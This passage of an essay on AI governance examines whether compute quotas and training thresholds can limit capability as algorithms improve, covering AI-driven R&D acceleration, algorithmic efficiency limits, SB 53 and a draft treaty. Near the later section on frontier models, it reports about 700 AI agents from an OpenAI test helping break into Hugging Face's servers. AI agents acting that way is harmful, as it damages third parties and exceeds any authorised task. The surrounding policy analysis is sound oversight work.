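The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) regrets in *AI R&D Is Accelerating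 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis is the part most relevant to a hardware quota.

Doubling overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. In a Cobb–Douglas model that weights thinking and experiments equally, thinking must have sped up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Faster research also makes ideas harder to find sooner, and accounting for this brings Cotra's rough estimate to tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

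Davidson, who helped build the models, revised his views in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He thinks the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, in which extra labour barely helps unless compute growth accelerates too. At $\rho = -1.2$, for example, research could never go even twice as fast on fixed compute. But he still considers a later bottleneck plausible, and he always thought that version more likely. He now sees more reason to expect accelerating progress after full automation, but writes that it "could go either way".

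Anthropic's compute was not fixed, though, so its record is a poor test of what a quota would do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to $L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$, where $L$ is labour and $K$ is compute. Doubling the rate of progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Allowing for growth in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half and concludes that the evidence favours rules that restrict research compute. He infers that growth from Anthropic's incentives, so figures for its actual research compute could still overturn his adjustment.

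### A laboratory and a single mind

When a model becomes more efficient, a laboratory with a large fixed stock of chips can run more copies of it as researchers. A digital person under a quota on operations per second thinks faster instead, twice as fast if a new method halves the operations in each thought. The feedback loop therefore works in much the same way, and it avoids some waste because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate a colleague's work.

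But $r$ refers to cumulative effort, so a single mind's work adds little to the total. Suppose humans and AI systems have already put the equivalent of 100,000 years of one researcher's work into learning algorithms, and $r$ is 1.2. The next doubling of efficiency then takes another 78,000 years of work. A digital person working alone at human speed would need all 78,000 years, and one that thought a thousand times as fast would still need 78. A laboratory running a million AI researchers at human speed would finish in about a month, if it had enough compute for the experiments.

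A neglected problem is much easier to make progress on. If only 50 years of work have gone into the code that runs a particular kind of emulated brain, the first doubling takes another 39 years of work, which a mind a hundred times as fast as a human could do in under five months. Private enhancement is therefore most likely in software that few others have studied, including changes a person has made to its own mind.

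Experiments are also a heavier burden for a digital person, whose quota has to cover thinking as well. Epoch AI estimated, in work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. In the Cobb–Douglas form with equal weights, a digital person does best by spending half the quota on experiments, and so would think at half speed for as long as the research lasted. If the quota only just covers ordinary thinking, any idea that needs a test on a full-size copy hits the bottleneck immediately.

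Retraining causes a similar problem. Eth and Davidson say the other main obstacle to an explosion is that each new generation of models takes months to train, though they expect better algorithms to shorten that time. A laboratory's current models can keep working while their successor trains, but a single mind must either pause or work more slowly while the training takes longer.

These handicaps largely disappear if many digital persons cooperate. A million of them, each within a personal quota, have as much thinking power as a very large laboratory, and whatever one discovers makes the others better researchers. A quota per mind does not prevent this. A ban on pooling hardware would keep them from testing methods that only work in training runs larger than any one quota, which would be a serious restriction if most of the remaining gains depend on scale. But they could still divide up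 thousands of small experiments and share the results without any of them exceeding its quota.

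## Upper limits on what a fixed machine can do

Some economic models of self-improvement assume a ceiling on software quality, and any fixed machine has one. A machine with $M$ bits of memory can hold at most $2^M$ different combinations of program and data. If each combination is run on the same test under the same time limit, at least one gets the highest score, and no discovery can raise the machine's score above that.

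This argument doesn't help locate the ceiling. Even 1,000 bits of memory, enough for about 125 letters, can hold any of about $10^{301}$ programs, far too many to try. The ceiling's location matters because a quota's usefulness depends on how far below it today's algorithms are.

### Algorithms outside machine learning

Computer scientists have improved algorithms for decades, with very uneven results. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. A family is all the exact methods for one problem. They counted a new method as an improvement if it made the number of steps grow more slowly with the problem's size $n$, for example as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$.

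Just under half the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential-time method. One example is arranging a search tree to make the average lookup as short as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about $n^3$ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced this to about $n \log n$. Half a century later, no exact method had improved on that growth rate.

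Better algorithms have helped more with larger problems. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. A mind whose quota restricts it to small problems benefits less from better algorithms, as with scale-dependent gains in machine learning.

Improvements also came in rare jumps, averaging only 1.44 per family after the first algorithm, and became less frequent after the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been optimal, or that the easy discoveries were gone, but their data don't show which explanation is right. A more capable researcher might still find large improvements if only the easy discoveries are gone, but could not improve algorithms that are already optimal.

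Their survey covers only exact methods, and a mind can often manage with a good approximate answer. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined practical performance in fields such as game playing, factoring and physics simulation, and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware.

Some of Grace's data come from fixed hardware. In competitions for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, all entrants ran on the same machines, and performance rose by 5 to 15% a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimisation used in planning, improved much faster, roughly doubling in speed every year. Over ten years, 5% a year compounds to a 1.6-fold gain, and yearly doubling to about 1,000-fold. Grace warns that the fastest examples are probably unrepresentative, because people tend to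 choose them after the fact to illustrate progress.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess gives a more direct test, because a modern program can be slowed to the speed of an old machine. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's can expect to score about 64% of the points in their games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2850.

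Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how much computing power a modern chess program would have needed to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine, had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and matched its speed to that of old processors. On 2019 hardware, at about 100,000 million instructions per second, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. It needed only 68 million instructions per second to reach 2850, and a 486 desktop computer from 1994 performed about 70 million. With modern software, an ordinary computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

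Hippke estimates the benefit of modern algorithms at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The test was a simulation that gave the program more memory than a very old computer might have had.

The advantage shrinks on the even slower 386, since no program can do much with so few steps. Hippke expects little further improvement at the speed of a 486, and guesses that the total gain at that speed will stay below a thousandfold. The best method also depends on the machine. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and a large network might not run on such a machine.

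Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) later ran the comparison in reverse and found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. The software improvement was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 1.5 each year, though it was measured only in fast games. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast over the same period. Hippke had also tried Rebel 6, a much older program, but it lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure.

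Chess has a ceiling because the game is finite and perfect play exists. But it is a narrow task with a clear score and decades of work behind it. The experiments show that a fixed machine can improve a great deal and that the improvement stops sooner on a slow one, but they don't show how much a general mind could improve.

### What theory can prove

For a few tasks, mathematicians have proved the minimum amount of work required. Sorting is the standard example. Three items can be in six different orders. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and some cases need a third. In general, a program that sorts $n$ items by comparing pairs needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 19 million, so no later method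 that compares pairs can reduce the worst case by more than about 2.5%.

The proof covers only programs that sort by comparing pairs of items. Counting sort instead counts how often each value occurs, which works well when there are not too many possible values. It takes about $4n$ steps, or 4 million for a million items. So even a correct proof of a minimum number of steps may not limit a mind that finds a different kind of method.

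The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, applies to every kind of program. It guarantees that some problems become solvable only with more time, however good the algorithm. For example, some problem is solvable in about $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$. The proof constructs one:

1. Take the text of any program as input.
2. Run that program on its own text for up to $n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input.
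3. If it answers yes, answer no. Otherwise, answer yes.

No program that always finishes within $n^2$ steps can solve this problem, because when given its own text as input, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. A machine with somewhat more time can solve it by following the recipe. So a limit on operations always makes some problems impossible to solve within that limit, although this one has no practical use.

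A best algorithm need not exist if inputs can be arbitrarily large. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes a hypothetical problem with algorithms that take $n^{2.1}$ steps, $n^{2.01}$, $n^{2.001}$ and so on without end. Each algorithm is faster than the one before on large enough inputs.

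Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some problems, every program has a much faster alternative. On all but a finite number of inputs, the second program takes at most $t$ steps where the first takes at least $2^t$. Where the first takes $10^{30}$ steps, the second takes about 100, and a third is faster than the second by a similar margin. This is consistent with a ceiling for a fixed machine, because the exceptions can include every input that fits in the machine's memory, and the faster programs may be too long to store.

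In 2002 Marcus Hutter described a single algorithm that is close to the fastest possible for every well-defined problem. It searches systematically for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, while running the fastest program for which it has found such a proof. Apart from some overheads, it takes at most about five times as long as the best program that has such a proof. However, installing it would not make a mind under a quota any more capable, because the proof search takes on the order of $2^L$ steps, where $L$ is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 200 bits, or about 25 characters, would take about $10^{60}$ steps, which is more than $10^{32}$ years at $10^{20}$ steps a second.

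Shane Legg's 2006 theorem on prediction is more relevant to a memory quota. Suppose a program predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s by guessing 0 first and then guessing that each digit will repeat the last one. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … makes every guess wrong, although the pattern is simple. Such a sequence exists for every predictor, and can be produced by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess.

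The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence that defeats a predictor is barely more complex than the predictor, because a program can produce it using the predictor's own code plus one short instruction. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must therefore have a complexity of about $n$ or more. However good its algorithms, a mind with $M$ bits of memory cannot learn every pattern of complexity much greater than $M$ bits, since whatever it learns also takes up memory. But it may never encounter the patterns it cannot learn, so the theorem limits a mind's generality more than its usefulness.

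Legg also showed that, from any fixed set of axioms, it is possible to prove a particular predictor's power only up to some level. A mind that required such a proof before each upgrade would eventually have to stop upgrading.

### Why so few minimums are known

A researcher can show that a task takes little computation by finding one fast algorithm, but showing that it takes a lot requires ruling out every fast algorithm, including ones that nobody has thought of. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that hard tasks are common, since most yes-or-no functions of 100 bits need about $10^{28}$ logic gates. But he proved this by counting functions and circuits, which doesn't identify a useful function that is hard.

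Researchers therefore relied on assumptions. In 2016, Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* acknowledged that nobody had the tools to prove strong lower bounds, and predicted that the main assumptions were unlikely to be disproved soon. Several of them were disproved in October 2026, mostly by AI.

The best-known proposed limit was the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. Trying every choice takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis held that the running time of any method must grow exponentially with $n$, though possibly more slowly than $2^n$. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another.

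Neither result makes a real machine more capable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm does no better than exhaustive search until a formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which no physical computer could store. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

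Another assumption concerned 3SUM, the problem of whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Most experts believed that no algorithm could do much better than $n^2$ steps. Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) reduced this to $n^{1.9992}$ in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. If the old and new algorithms have the same constant factors, the saving is about 1% on a list of a million numbers, and reaches a factor of two only when the list has about $10^{376}$. The old belief was therefore false, although the improvement makes almost no practical difference. Experts had held it largely because many people had failed to find anything better. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) points out that such failures are not mathematical evidence.

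Neural networks spend most of their compute on matrix multiplication, which now has a proved minimum. The method taught in school takes $n^3$ multiplications for two $n \times n$ matrices. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI reduced the exponent to 2.25 in October 2026 and proved the next month that any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. When $n$ is 10,000, the school method takes $10^{12}$ multiplications and the proved minimum is $5 \times 10^8$, so better algorithms of this kind can save at most a factor of 2,000 at that size.

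A mind would probably save much less than that. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the line of fast algorithms that began in 1990, because those algorithms have enormous constant factors. On the other hand, the minimum doesn't cover programs that manipulate individual bits instead of doing arithmetic on whole numbers. It also applies to only one step of the computation, and a mind could switch to a network that needs fewer or smaller matrix products, as mixture-of-experts models already do.

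The most important open question is whether P equals NP, which asks if a computer can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions it can efficiently check. "Efficiently" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If P equals NP and the algorithm is practical, a mind with a modest quota could break most codes and find any reasonably short mathematical proof. Most experts believe that P does not equal NP, but the question was still open in late 2026. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects a proof to require new techniques that AI won't find by itself.

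In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved a related algebraic conjecture about the permanent of a matrix. For a $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The determinant of a large matrix is easy to compute, but *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the two companies proved that the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

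Even this breakthrough leaves a huge gap between the proved minimum and the best known method. Anthropic's minimum grows like $e^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$, while the best known method takes about $2^n$ steps. For a million-by-million matrix, ignoring constants, the proved minimum is about $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ steps, fewer than the standard method takes for the determinant, while the best known method takes about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

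A proof that P does not equal NP would also say less about whether a quota limits capability than it might seem, because it would concern only the hardest cases of a problem as its inputs grow. SAT is hard in that sense, yet solvers handle many large formulas from industry. Fortnow struggles to think of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that still require P to equal NP. A mind could therefore become extremely capable in practice without an efficient method for the worst cases.

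### The human brain as a yardstick

Theory cannot locate the ceiling, so the best evidence about how much room remains comes from the human brain. By a common estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At that rate, a person who reaches expert level after thirty years, or about $10^9$ seconds, has used about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, compare this with a training run of $10^{28}$ FLOP, their assumption for an AI that could take over AI research. If the AI and the human worked equally well per operation once trained, the human would have learned with 10,000 times less compute.

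The comparison is rough, and Davidson and Houlden give a range of 100-fold to a million-fold. It also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's learning algorithm. A mind that copied the algorithm would not have to repeat that search, but whoever had to rediscover it might. Still, if the estimate is about right, the brain shows that at least one algorithm can learn that efficiently.

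Compared with the brain, the compute caps in Keep the Future Human are high. The $10^{27}$ FLOP limit would cover a thousand human educations, and the $10^{20}$ FLOP/s limit would run 100,000 minds as efficient as a brain. Even the low end of Sotala's range for an upload, $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, is a thousand times the estimate for the brain. If engineers could reproduce what the neurons compute without simulating how they do it, the uploaded person might think a thousand times faster on the same hardware.

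Human learning is unlikely to be the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list ways to improve on it and guess how much each might save:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| A better balance between brain size and amount of experience | 10 to 100,000 |
| More of life spent on relevant study | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the physical constraints of brain tissue | 3 to 100 |
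| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between minds | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI training and human learning brings the total to 6 to 16. An earlier note from Forethought, where Davidson works, estimates about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range of 9 to 17, starting from a hypothetical training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP.

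These totals are mostly guesswork, and not all of the gains would be available to a digital person. The largest item applies the Chinchilla rule to the brain, which has perhaps $10^{14}$ synapses but takes in only about $10^9$ moments of experience in 30 years. Under the rule, there should be about 20 pieces of data per parameter, which suggests a much smaller brain with a far longer education. Someone designing a new mind could try that, but an existing person could not make the change and stay much the same person. Two more items amount to better schooling, and the last item helps groups more than individuals. The remaining three concern the mind's own machinery, and their gains multiply to between 27-fold and 30,000-fold.

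Even the lower of those figures would seriously weaken a quota. But there is little evidence in the history of AI for the highest totals. Davidson and Houlden note that the largest gain Epoch AI had measured was about a 100-fold fall, over three years, in the compute needed to match GPT-2.

Their estimates concern getting more ability from the same compute. They think there is much less room to get the same ability from less compute, because nobody could train a human-level mind with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. A low enough quota would therefore certainly limit a mind's capability, though it might also be too low to run a person.

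### Energy efficiency is a separate matter

The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain, for its size, is within about a factor of ten of the physical limits on energy efficiency, which may seem to contradict these estimates. A graphics chip with similar throughput uses around 300 watts, while the brain uses about 10. If the essay is right, a machine that matches the brain has little room left to improve its hardware.

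Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine gets from a joule, while algorithmic efficiency is how much ability it gets from an operation. A brain could be near the limit of energy efficiency and still be far from the limit of algorithmic efficiency. The essay states that it does not directly address whether the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. It argues that brains need very few steps for each thought, since neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and infers that even a superintelligence could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. That would limit a mind's speed, but the mind could still have better thoughts in the same number of steps.

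Physics limits how much computation an energy quota allows. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Forethought uses this principle to calculate a maximum of about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule for ordinary computing, compared with about $10^{13}$ for current chips. A mind allowed one kilowatt therefore could not exceed about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP/s unless engineers learned to build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information.

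This ceiling is three million times what current chips achieve. *Brain Efficiency* puts it much lower, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the efficiency of 2021 graphics chips, because it counts the energy needed to send signals through wires and to keep errors rare. On that view, an energy quota limits the number of operations fairly well.

### What a quota does guarantee

A quota on operations per second sets a minimum time for any task with a known minimum number of steps. Suppose a mind has to find one record in an unsorted archive of $10^{24}$ records. In the worst case it must look at all of them, which takes at least 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, at $10^{20}$ operations a second. No algorithm can lower that minimum unless someone has already organised the archive.

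A memory quota limits what a mind can store, because no method can compress random data. The quota also rules out replacing thought with large tables of answers. For example, chess programs can consult databases of every position with up to seven pieces. These databases take up about 140 terabytes and, in Hippke's estimate, add about 50 rating points. A mind with less memory than that must work out these endings or play them slightly worse.

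The limit on brute-force search is the most useful in practice. A 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. Even if each guess took only one operation, a mind running at $10^{20}$ FLOP/s would need about 100 billion years to try them all. Raising the quota a thousandfold would help only as much as shortening the key by 10 bits. Unlike the limits on storage and on searching an archive, this one depends on the unproved assumption that the cipher has no weakness that would allow a faster attack.

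But a limit on brute force doesn't limit what a mind can achieve by other methods. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level with about 1/1,500 of the computing power it had on 2019 hardware. Nobody has proved a minimum amount of compute for persuasion, planning or invention, and humans do all three on roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. A quota large enough to run even the most efficient upload at normal human speed allows a thousand times as much.

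## Compute thresholds in practice and proposals to repair them

Some governments already regulate AI models according to how much compute went into training them, though none has yet rationed a digital person's hardware. Their laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A threshold is milder than a quota, because a developer who crosses it may still build the model but takes on duties such as publishing a safety plan. Both depend on the assumption that a system built with little compute can't be very capable, and lawmakers have had some time to see how well that assumption holds as algorithms improve.

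### The thresholds in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses $10^{26}$. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and most of the duties apply only to companies that also had revenues above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

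Heim and Koessler (2024) made a good argument for using compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A regulator can measure it before anyone has tested or released the model, and outsiders can check the figure. They recommended it only as a first filter. Developers who cross the threshold should have to notify the regulator and face closer scrutiny, and the results should inform which precautions they must take. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was so uncertain, and changing so quickly, that the thresholds were likely to fail.

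The compute count has become less informative since then. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, so a higher total usually meant a larger model trained on more text. Developers now also use other AI models to write training text, grade answers and act as teachers. This can take a lot of compute and improve the final model considerably, but the rules often leave that compute out of the total.

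A legislature that expects such changes can reserve the power to move the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold to keep up with algorithmic improvements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate models below the threshold directly.

California twice considered this kind of flexibility and dropped it. An early version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ FLOP and any model that matched their benchmark performance with less compute. The second test set a threshold on $E$ instead of $C$ in the notation $E = A \times C$, and critics reasonably asked which benchmarks would count. Later amendments would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

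In July 2025, SB 53 still had a similar provision, which authorised the Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer as technology advanced, according to the committee analysis *SB53 APCP analysis July 2025* (2025). *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) records that by September the bill's sponsors had removed that power and excluded models below the compute threshold, in order to satisfy opponents. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature concedes that models behind the frontier may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

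### Frontier models below the threshold

That day may have come sooner than the legislature expected. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and he acknowledged that publishing them would hurt Anthropic competitively.

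When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the $10^{26}$ threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended $10^{25}$ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

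McCandlish gave the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of what the higher threshold misses. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI test took part in breaking into the platform's servers. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. The official may have meant that the attack was not serious enough to count as critical, but McCandlish blames the compute threshold.

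David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. When a federal bill using that number circulated in October, he warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He later said that $10^{25}$ is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The burden on small companies is a fair concern, but a revenue test like California's would largely remove it. His comparison with leading models is less persuasive after McCandlish's disclosure, because he assumes that every model worth regulating is about as large as the largest one.

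The largest models may well be that big. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who speculated that Anthropic's Mythos took around $10^{27}$ FLOP. This is consistent with McCandlish's statement, which covers most of the year's models but not all.

On LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, and added that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about the hardware behind AI models, was less alarmed. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and that methods developed since are about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, matching Fable 5.0 would still take $10^{26}$ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. But by the same reasoning, another threefold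 gain would lower the requirement for Fable 5.0 to about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

The disclosure probably overstates how capable a model trained from scratch below the threshold can be. Nesov suspects that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from the much larger Mythos 5. If so, its compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher, as DistilBERT's did. Still, only a few models exceeded the threshold in 2025, and it did not cover some of the most capable models of 2026.

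Lowering the SB 53 threshold to $10^{25}$ would help for a limited time. Suppose $10^{26}$ was the right threshold when the law passed. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8 months, $10^{25}$ will achieve what $10^{26}$ did then after 27 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess with post-training included, that will take only 12 months, and the change would already be overdue.

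### A limit that falls as algorithms improve

The obvious repair is to keep lowering the number. In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI, and said that it should move down over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. If efficiency doubles every $h$ months, the limit after $t$ months should be

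$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

where $C_0$ is the limit at the start. Efficiency $A$ grows by a factor of $2^{t/h}$ over the same period, so effective compute, $A \times C$, stays where it was.

The formula is easy to apply once somebody has chosen $h$, but the available estimates lead to very different laws:

| Basis for the estimate | Halving time of the limit | Cut over five years | Where a limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP ends |
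|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest rate Whitfill's argument allows | 76 months | 1.7-fold | $6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Fixed budget of $10^{18}$ FLOP | 13 months | 25-fold | $4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Historical record of language models | 8 months | 180-fold | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Ho's best guess, with post-training | 3.6 months | 100,000-fold | $10^{21}$ |

After five years, the limit would be about half of what GPT-2 took to train in 2019 at the fastest rate, and almost unchanged at the slowest. Even confusing the two middle rows would matter. If a legislature plans for 13 months and the true figure is 8, effective compute at the limit grows about sevenfold in five years. If it makes the opposite mistake, the limit ends up about seven times as strict as intended.

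There may also be no single correct $h$, because some gains shrink as the limit falls. The Chinchilla rule, for example, gave a nearly tenfold gain at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and almost none at $10^{20}$. A government that lowered its limit from the higher budget to the lower would already have removed that gain, and a further cut to offset it would penalize developers twice. The schedule would therefore have to depend on the size of the limit as well as the date.

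A falling limit also gets harder to enforce. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP keeps 10,000 chips busy for about nine and a half months if each chip performs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s and spends 40% of its time on useful work. An inspector can find a building that holds 10,000 chips. If the limit halves every eight months, then after five years an illegal run could take just 55 chips over the same period, few enough to fit in a few racks.

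Yudkowsky proposed lowering the compute limit for AI training, which would prevent new models but leave existing ones as they are. Lowering a quota on operations per second would take hardware away from people who are already using it, including those who have never changed anything about themselves.

Suppose an upload runs at $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, the low end of Sotala's range, under a quota that starts at $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. If the quota halves every 8 months, it falls below what she needs to think at normal human speed after about four and a half years. After ten years it allows about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s, and one day of her thought takes 328 days. If it halves every 13 months, she runs at a sixth of normal speed after ten years. Her quota would shrink because programmers had found better ways of training language models, even though those methods may not make simulating neurons more efficient.

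She could keep up by adopting every improvement that does apply to her, but then a law intended to prevent enhancement would make enhancement necessary for a normal life.

A legislature could soften the rule by guaranteeing every person at least the $10^{18}$ FLOP/s that the most efficient uploads need. This floor would be humane, but it would give up the limit on everyone who needs less. By the lowest estimate in Sotala's collection, a human-level mind might run on $10^{11}$ FLOP/s, and the floor would give such a mind ten million times that. Lowering personal quotas only for people who have enhanced themselves would be fairer, but it would first require identifying them.

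The falling quota also rewards secrecy. If officials lower it in step with measured progress, a digital person who publishes a better algorithm reduces everyone's hardware allowance, including her own and her friends'. If she keeps it private, the quota stays where it is and she alone gets more out of it. The rule would discourage people from sharing their discoveries, even though an equal quota has equal effects only when they do.

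### A cap combined with limits on research

Another proposed repair is to keep the compute threshold fixed and try to stop the algorithms from improving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, contains the most detailed version, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It prohibits training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The coalition can change these numbers later. To enforce them, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and monitor how the chips are used.

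The cap is well below the frontier. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, at about $5 \times 10^{24}$. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expect models at the cap to be more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

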